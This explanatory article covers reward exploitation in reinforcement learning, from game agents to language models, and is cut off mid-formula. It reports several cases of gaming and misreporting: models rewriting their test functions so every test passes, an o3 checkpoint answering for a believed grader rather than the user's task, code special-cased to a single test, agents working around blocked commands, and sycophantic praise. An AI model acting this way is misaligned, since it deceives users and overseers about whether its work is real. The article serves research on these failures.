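# Reward exploitation in reinforcement learning, from game-playing systems to language models

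## How reinforcement learning trains a game player and a language model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, and an algorithm then adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Supervised learning, by contrast, trains a system to reproduce correct answers prepared in advance. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning in the 2010s were in games, including Atari games, Go and the multiplayer video game Dota 2. Since about 2022, it has also been a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

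Somebody has to define the score, and the definition does not always match what the designers want. When a system scores highly in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, researchers call this reward exploitation, "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Understanding how it can happen requires knowing how training works, which is much the same for a game player and a chatbot.

### Policy, rollout, reward, update

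The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In the systems described here, it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a full game or a full written answer. The reward function assigns a number to the rollout. An update then changes the parameters slightly, the changed policy produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

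*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a generate–evaluate–update loop. The loop is distinctive because the policy produces its own training data. Every update changes the policy, so the trainer has to keep generating new rollouts rather than just reuse old ones.

### The policy gradient

When a player wins a game after several hundred moves, some of the moves were good and some were probably blunders, but the result does not show which. Policy-gradient methods deal with this by averaging over many rollouts. They make every action in a successful rollout a little more likely and every action in a failed one a little less likely. Good actions appear more often in successful rollouts, and the effects of chance tend to cancel out.

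Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the direction of the update as

g = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better things went than expected, and E is the average over the sampled steps. If a player wins 60% of games from some position, and a win counts 1 and a loss 0, then the moves made after that position get an advantage of +0.4 if the player wins and −0.6 if it loses. In *Lecture 4* of his course on training language models, Lambert reads the formula the same way, as finding the direction that makes each token (a word or piece of a word) more likely and then scaling it by how good the token was.

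The formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so the reward can come from a game engine, a suite of software tests or another neural network.

### PPO and the clipped ratio

Rollouts take a lot of computation, so a trainer would like to make several updates from each batch. But the formula above holds only for the policy that produced the batch, and the first update changes that policy. Schulman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that repeated steps on the same data often led to "destructively large policy updates". They developed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to change the policy too much based on one batch.

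PPO tracks a ratio r for each action: its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. At the start r is 1. For each step the algorithm then maximises

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds r within the stated range and ε is a small number, typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10 and the action turned out well, with an advantage of 2. After a few steps on the batch, the new policy gives it a probability of 0.15, so r is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, and the clipped term, which caps r at 1.2, is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller value, 2.4. Because this value is the same for any probability of 0.12 or higher, the action no longer pushes its own probability up.

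Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose the same action has an advantage of −2, but its probability has risen to 0.15 because updates meant for other actions changed parameters they share. The unclipped term is now −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4. PPO takes the smaller, unclipped term, which increases as the probability falls, so the update lowers the action's probability.

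Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method with no clip or penalty averaged −0.39, though a single task, a running "half cheetah", pulled the average below zero. The clip restrains each round of updates but doesn't limit how much the policy changes over thousands of rounds. To limit that total change, trainers of language models often add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy is from a trusted reference model.

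### The loop in a game

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into a common testbed. Its software wraps an emulator of the console. At each step the learner receives the current screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and returns one of 18 joystick actions. The emulator then advances the game, and the reward is typically the change in score since the previous frame. An episode ends when the game ends or, in the paper's experiments, after five minutes of play. The neural network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) learned in the same loop from raw pixels and score changes, but it used Q-learning rather than a policy gradient.

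OpenAI Five used PPO to run the loop on a much harder game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the game engine sends the policy about 16,000 values at each step. These encode roughly what a human player could see, such as the positions and health of units. The policy then picks one action from the 8,000 to 80,000 available, a number that depends on the hero. This happens every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in a game of Go.

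The policy trained through self-play, with the latest version playing against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. Meanwhile, other machines computed the updates on batches of one to three million time steps.

The team wanted its system to win at Dota 2, and the game's rules determine who wins. The training reward also included signals for events such as characters dying and resources being collected. Team members chose these at the start of the project based on their familiarity with the game, and Berner and colleagues report that the extra signals were important for training to succeed.

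### The loop in a language model

A language model is already a policy, since at each point in a text it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other parts of reinforcement learning apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended. There is no opponent or dice, so the only randomness comes from how the trainer samples from the policy. The rollout is the finished answer. Its reward is usually zero at every token except the last, when a grader (any program or model that scores rollouts) scores the whole answer.

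This is a little more complicated for agents that use tools. For example, a coding agent may run a program halfway through its rollout, and any error message then becomes part of the state.

No rulebook scores an essay or a piece of advice, so the reward has to come from somewhere else. One answer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shows the procedure in its standard form:

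1. Human labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learns to imitate them by supervised training.
2. Labelers rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score.
3. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the language model.

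The reward model is trained to treat the difference between two answers' scores as the log odds that a labeler prefers the first answer, so a one-point difference means a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The last step, PPO, used 31,000 prompts without human labels, so human judgement influenced the model during that step only through the reward model.

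When a program can check the result, it can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper kept the RLHF objective but used a checking function in place of the reward model, giving 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a school mathematics problem, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution. For an instruction with a checkable constraint, it tests whether the answer satisfies the constraint.

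The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without any supervised imitation. A matching program checked mathematical answers, and test cases checked code. An equally weighted "format" reward was given for putting the reasoning between designated tags, but the reasoning itself was not scored. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers left proofs out of the training problems because their correctness was hard to determine. For the full R1 model, they combined rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks with reward models for general requests.

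### Value networks, and GRPO without one

The advantage in the policy gradient measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. PPO normally gets the expectation from a value network, also called a critic, which predicts the remaining reward from a given state. The value network learns by regression on the rewards that later arrive. If its estimate of the chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a move, the move gets credit for the difference, even if the player later loses. In OpenAI Five, one network produced both the policy and the value estimate.

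A language model's value network takes a lot of memory because it is usually about as large as the policy. Lambert counts four models in memory for PPO with a reward model: the policy, value network, reference model and reward model. For a model of seven billion parameters, each takes roughly 14 gigabytes. The value network is also hard to train, since the only real reward tends to come at the end of the answer. DeepSeek's researchers add that a model which reasons at length may revise or contradict its early steps, so a half-finished answer is a poor guide to the final score.

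*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers then get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. GRPO uses these advantages with the same clipped ratio as PPO.

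Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, including tokens in the unnecessary steps of a correct answer. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much computation as any other. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question, and R1-Zero used 16.

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers stopped using value networks, but whether to use them is again an open question. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO tended to catch up as the batches grew. On long command-line tasks, GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch they tried, 2,048 rollouts, and they ran each setting only once. *T1* (2026),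 which also trains agents for command-line work, uses PPO with a separate full-size value network.

### The two settings compared

The time a rollout takes varies widely. The Atari emulator can run at 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times normal speed. OpenAI Five's training games ran at about half normal speed, because the machines could then run more than twice as many games at once. A language model has to run its whole network for each token it writes. Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took 49% to 58% of the time in a training step, and they cite earlier measurements from 70% to over 90%. In a coding-agent experiment in *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8% of the running time even though they were assigned four times as many processors as the updates.

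| | Game player | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Score or result under the game's rules, sometimes with signals that designers add | A reward model trained on preferences (RLHF) or a checking program (RLVR) |
| Cost of a rollout | Very low for Atari; substantial for Dota 2 | High; often more than half of training time |
| Length | About 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go, 20,000 decisions in Dota 2 | Up to 1,024 tokens in DeepSeekMath, up to 65,536 in R1-Zero |
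| Starting knowledge | Usually none of the game | Pretraining on a large body of text, often followed by supervised imitation |
| Is the score the goal itself? | Often, when the reward is the game's own score or result; only partly in Dota 2, with its added signals | In RLHF, no: it estimates what labelers prefer. In RLVR, only for the part of the task that the program checks |

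## What counts as exploiting a reward

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race around a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and earn no points directly for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the team assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained the agent to raise its score.

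The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than human players' and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

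Later accounts sometimes blur where the reward came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that makes a task easier to learn, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score. The agent played better than people do by that score, and failed by a standard the developers had in mind but hadn't specified. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon.

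### The definition of a hackable proxy

The boat race has two measures of success. The points are the proxy reward, the number that training tries to raise, and finishing the race is the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong between the two. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

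J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value while lowering the expected value of the true reward. If no change of policy does this, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the reward function gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms.

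| Policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable.

Leaving something out of a reward function is not always harmful. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, only the kitchen is missing, and it is never worth more than a rewarded room. No choice of rooms can then raise the proxy while lowering the true value. Small errors in the weights can also be harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the robot earns 1 for each, the proxy is safe because any two rooms are worth more than one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen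 alone. These guarantees hold only if the robot chooses its rooms deterministically, because almost every imperfect proxy becomes hackable once policies can act at random.

The definition applies to a pair of reward functions in a given environment with a given set of policies, not to a particular trained system. An unhackable proxy rules out exploitation, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable one is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the bad policy. Exploitation occurs when training does reach it, as it did with the boat.

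Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy and the true reward disagree only about a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true value. For example, an agent trained to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and receive no reward for it, but it is unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes.

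*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. This requirement excludes a reward function that is the exact negative of the true one. Maximising it does harm, but no designer would have mistaken it for a good measure, so calling the result reward hacking seems wrong. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it is under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J_true(π*) < J_true(π_base), where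 π* is the best policy according to the proxy.

This version usefully adds a threshold, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy for CoastRunners is a typical human player who finishes races, the circling boat does worse and has hacked its reward. If the base policy is untrained and never finishes, the circling boat does no worse and has not hacked its reward.

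Both definitions also take the true objective as given. In practice, someone has to specify it, and many disputes about whether a behaviour counts as exploitation are disagreements about what the true objective is.

### A surprising move that wins

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board, although Go players learn to play that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reports that about a hundred moves later, the stone was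 in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

AlphaGo's move 37 resembles the circling boat's behavior in that both systems did better by playing differently from people, but move 37 doesn't count as exploiting a reward. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and its training reinforced winning. The proxy and the true objective were the same, so no change of policy could raise one and lower the other.

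Krakovna and colleagues compare move 37 with the behaviour of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm collected it by flipping the red block over. They place both on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and write that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds. That is true for an observer who sees only the behaviour, since both solutions are strange and score well. But someone who knows what the designers wanted can easily tell these two cases apart, because the arm's designers wanted a stack of blocks and did not get one.

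### A correct reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on it with PPO. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and everything else gave 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

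Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent placed in a new environment keeps its abilities but gets a low reward because it acts as though it were pursuing some other goal. In the game CoinRun, that goal appears to be moving right, which always led to the coin during training.

This failure differs from exploitation in the score the agent earns. The boat scored highly but disappointed its designers, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward function that was right. The problem can be hard to see when the agent often succeeds. In a repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

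The remedy is also different, since changing the training levels helped and changing the reward would not have. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

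Krakovna and colleagues would draw the line differently, because they count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By that standard, a set of levels with the coin always on the right is a badly specified task. The narrower usage is still helpful because it helps a developer decide whether to repair the reward or the training data.

### Tampering with the reward itself

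An agent can also get a high reward by interfering with whatever calculates it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on its own reward process, and divides it into two types. In one, the agent changes the reward function, either by altering the program or by influencing the feedback that trains it. In the other, it corrupts the information that the function receives about the world.

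In the 1950s, experimenters put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that activated them so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. In a hypothetical example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own updates and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

The boat earned its points under the rules of the game, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such "gaming" from tampering. Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" more broadly, with tampering as a special case. They also doubt that tampering can be sharply distinguished from other reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects it can observe.

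The distinction matters to a designer mostly when choosing a fix. Rewarding the boat for finishing the race would remove the incentive to circle, but a better scoring formula would not stop an agent that can overwrite the score.

### Acting on a belief about the grader

In an evaluation that OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published in July 2026, a model had to generate a random odd number. The input also contained metadata, apparently included by accident, that showed a "grader" rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should therefore give an even number and answered 4. It was a late checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, from before any safety training.

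Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present this as an example of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The example illustrates the term but doesn't show how common the behaviour is. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they say they cherry-picked the transcripts, and they measure the tendency separately by changing what models believe about their graders.

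Reward-seeking is a reason for acting, while exploitation is a result, and each can occur without the other. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves well. Højmark and colleagues describe the opposite case, a model that has learned to mark every difficult software test as one to skip. This narrow habit exploits the reward without any reasoning about how the reward works. The circling boat is probably another example of exploitation without reward-seeking, since training that reinforced high-scoring moves is enough to explain the behavior OpenAI describes.

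The odd-number case is almost the reverse. The user stated the task plainly, but the model failed it for the sake of a score, acting on a belief about a grader. That score may never have existed, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the answer 4 earned any reward.

### Four hard cases

In the boat race, the developers set the task, chose the reward and judged the result. With language models, different people often fill these roles. The LessWrong essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two situations that usually share that name. Misspecified-reward exploitation occurs when training reinforces behaviour that the developers did not want to reward, so the developers' intention is what matters. Task gaming occurs when a model cheats on a task described in a prompt, so the user's intention is what matters. The two often occur together, but a model can cheat on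 a user's task even if no faulty reward ever taught it to.

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, sometimes by using glitches (programming errors) to skip parts of it. The game's makers did not intend this, but the competition's organisers set the task, so a run that uses glitches is legitimate if their rules allow it.

The people who choose a trained agent's reward have rarely written down a rule about glitches, so whether using one counts as exploiting the reward depends on what they wanted the agent for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to test a learning algorithm, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. They also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but used a flaw in the simulator to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together, which was a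 failure for anyone who wanted a walking robot.

Everitt and colleagues mention an error in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent that used this error to overwrite its score with a higher one would be tampering with its reward.

Programmers often use unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output for a given input. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts any list, and the model can see a test that uses the list 3, 1, 2. The model writes code that recognises this one list and returns 1, 2, 3. Whether this counts as exploiting the reward depends on what the user intended, or what the developers intended if it happens in training, and both wanted a function that sorts. The user made this explicit by asking for a function that sorts "any list". If the user had written only "make the tests pass", the code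 would do what the request literally said and the intention would be unstated, though most programmers would still recognise the trick.

An explicit ban on special-casing makes the violation clearer, but it also makes "specification gaming" a worse name for the behavior, because the model is breaking its instructions rather than following them too literally. The model can still be exploiting the reward if the reward depends only on the test result.

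This case also shows a limit of the formal definition, which requires the proxy reward to rise. A policy that writes honest, general code might get it right 70% of the time, while another always copies the expected outputs. Switching to the second policy raises the pass rate from 70% to 100% and lowers the share of working programs from 70% to zero, so the proxy is hackable. But if the honest policy always passed, both would earn the same proxy reward, and the pair would no longer meet the definition even though the copying policy's programs would still be useless.

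Looking up a published solution can be cheating or good work, depending on what the person who set the task wants. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) treats it as specification gaming when models search the web for answers to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, where evaluators want to know whether a model can find the weakness itself. Krakovna and colleagues give the human equivalent, a student who copies homework and gets the right answers without learning the material. But a company that needs to fix the same weakness would be glad if the model found a published answer and might be annoyed if it spent hours rediscovering one. A ban on searching for solutions makes the evaluators' intention clear, while a prompt that provides web access and only asks for the answer leaves the model to infer that it is taking a test.

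Flattery is a harder case because the person being misled also gives the reward. A simulated robot hand from 2017 is a simple precedent. It was trained to grasp an object, using people's comparisons of short videos of its behaviour. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Its developers added visual cues to help the raters judge depth. The raters' approval was a proxy for the developers' true objective, a hand that could grasp.

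Suppose a user asks what a language model thinks of a weak business plan, and raters prefer answers that praise it. If the developers wanted honest assessments, a model that learns from those ratings to praise the plan is exploiting the gap between approval and honesty. The user's question implies, but does not state, a wish for an honest opinion, and some users would rather have encouragement. Researchers classify the behaviour differently for much the same reason. The LessWrong essay lists flattery, or sycophancy, as exploitation of a training reward without task gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts it as specification gaming in deployment, where the user's intention matters.

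If a company wanted only approval, flattering answers would be what it asked for. Any complaint about them would be about the company's objective, and no definition of reward exploitation could settle it.

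## Why training against a fixed reward finds its errors

The argument that reinforcement learning tends to find the errors in its reward has five premises:

1. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want.
2. The proxy has errors, and some of them give a bad rollout too high a score.
3. While exploring, the policy sometimes produces one of those rollouts.
4. The update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, whatever earned the score.
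5. The grader stays the same while the policy changes.

Together, these premises imply that an exploit that appears even occasionally will become more common, because each appearance raises its probability and nothing in the training loop lowers it. The policy doesn't have to understand its grader or intend to deceive anyone for this to happen. But each premise can be false, and the exceptions help explain why only some training runs go wrong.

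### Where the premises can fail

Some tasks have an exact reward, such as winning at Go, but most rewards for language models are proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback, AI feedback and checking programs all compress a complicated goal into a simple score. A flawed grader may then give a valid proof and a made-up argument the same score.

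A proxy can be wrong without being exploitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one.

Random errors are often harmless too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a grader that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. In this model, the effect of training depends on the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.5, and training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect grader but reaches the same result. If the difference is negative, training makes the policy worse. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to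 the grading of Python problems, training switched from improving the policy to worsening it at about the predicted point.

This result holds only if the policy cannot learn to cause the errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, concludes that the type of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can trigger lead to a plateau or collapse. A grader's error rate can also change with the model it grades. One grader that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

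Training can reinforce only what the policy does. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a behaviour with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a very rare one may never appear. If each step uses 1,000 rollouts, an exploit with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about 63% of steps. One with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 steps. A system is therefore less likely to learn an exploit if it must stumble on a long and precise sequence of actions. Language models have less of this protection because they have already learned from pretraining what tests and graders look like.

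An update also depends on the advantage, not just the score, so training doesn't favor an exploit that scores no better than a legitimate solution. This is the most important objection to the argument, and the worked example below shows how much difference it makes.

Finally, developers can repair the grader. Each repair removes some errors, but training then continues against the repaired version until the next repair. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts that when the developers of a Qwen coding model blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The argument therefore applies to training between repairs, and it fails only if developers fix errors faster than the policy learns to use them.

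### A rare exploit takes over

Suppose a policy has two ways of responding to a set of very hard problems. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.3, and the policy cannot improve this rate because success depends on luck. An exploit always scores 1, but the policy initially uses it with a probability of 0.001. Each training step multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training that penalises each step for moving far from the current policy.

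Each step multiplies the odds of the exploit against an honest attempt by exp(0.1 × (1 − 0.3)) = exp(0.07), or about 1.07. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the number of steps to even odds is

ln(999) / 0.07 ≈ 99

| Step | Probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Problems honestly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 99 | 50.6% | 0.65 | 15% |
| 150 | 97.3% | 0.98 | 0.8% |

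A developer who watched only the average reward would see almost no change for 50 steps, then what looked like a breakthrough. Making the exploit ten times rarer at the start would delay the point at which the system uses it half the time by only about 33 steps, because the odds of using it grow exponentially.

The timing depends heavily on the update rule. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO without the penalty on each step, the probability of a rare behaviour grows at a rate proportional to the square of that probability. With the rewards and step size of this example, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the exploit would still become dominant eventually, but it would need about 14,500 steps to reach even odds. Real networks share parameters between problems, so neither number predicts how long a real run would take.

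If the policy can instead learn which answers are correct, rather than relying on luck, training can reinforce the successful 30% of honest attempts separately from the failures. The exploit is as easy to find as before and still scores 1, but it has no advantage over correct answers, which also score 1. Each step multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so correct answers remain about 300 times as likely as the exploit. Wrong answers score 0 and disappear, and the exploit levels off at about 0.33%.

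Hard tasks invite exploitation because correct answers may be rare at the start of training, even if the policy could learn them. If correct answers start with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the exploit with 1 in 1,000, the exploit ends up with 91% of the probability. Both score 1, so the reward does not then favour moving back towards correct answers.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied two small language models as they trained on medium and hard programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their code, though no prompt told them to. They tried this in many rollouts from the first training step, but their new tests usually still contained checks that their own programs failed. From about step 10, the models tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing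 the checks with print statements so that the tests always passed.

To find out whether the models went back to rewriting tests because they earned too little reward from honest solutions, Wu and Tang limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to the exploit. With easier problems and no limit, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other still solved too few and went back to rewriting tests.

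An exploit that works only some of the time can lose its advantage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a 2026 set of experiments on grader errors, the grader wrongly accepted rollouts that contained the trigger "python". When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with a correct grader. The worked example suggests that this happens because training favors a correct answer with a reward of 1 over an exploit with an average reward of 0.5, provided that the policy can learn to answer correctly.

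### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Skalse and colleagues proved that designing a proxy with no exploitable errors is nearly impossible if the policy can choose actions at random. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. The second kind is useless for training.

The cleaning robot shows how randomness causes the problem. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy reward is 1 for each room. This proxy is safe as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 for work worth 2. A robot that cleans both the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, earns 1.2 on average for work worth 1.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore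 raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value.

The general proof also relies on mixing policies. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward gives all policies the same value. Then some policy is best by both measures, and some policy is worst by both. A robot that picks one of these two at random can achieve any value in between, depending on the odds. So for any third policy, one mixture has the same proxy reward and one has the same true value. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the third policy by one measure and lower by the other, which would make the proxy hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same, whichever third policy we choose, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

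That proof covers policies that make one random choice at the start. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose at random at every step, as a language model does when it samples tokens. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered, or only those that act almost deterministically. For a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

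The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but it does not distinguish a tiny disagreement between the rewards from a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. Deciding how much optimisation is safe requires measurements.

### Overoptimization curves

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human labellers. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language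 model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured the distance d from the original policy as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

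The gold score, counted from 0 for the original policy, followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

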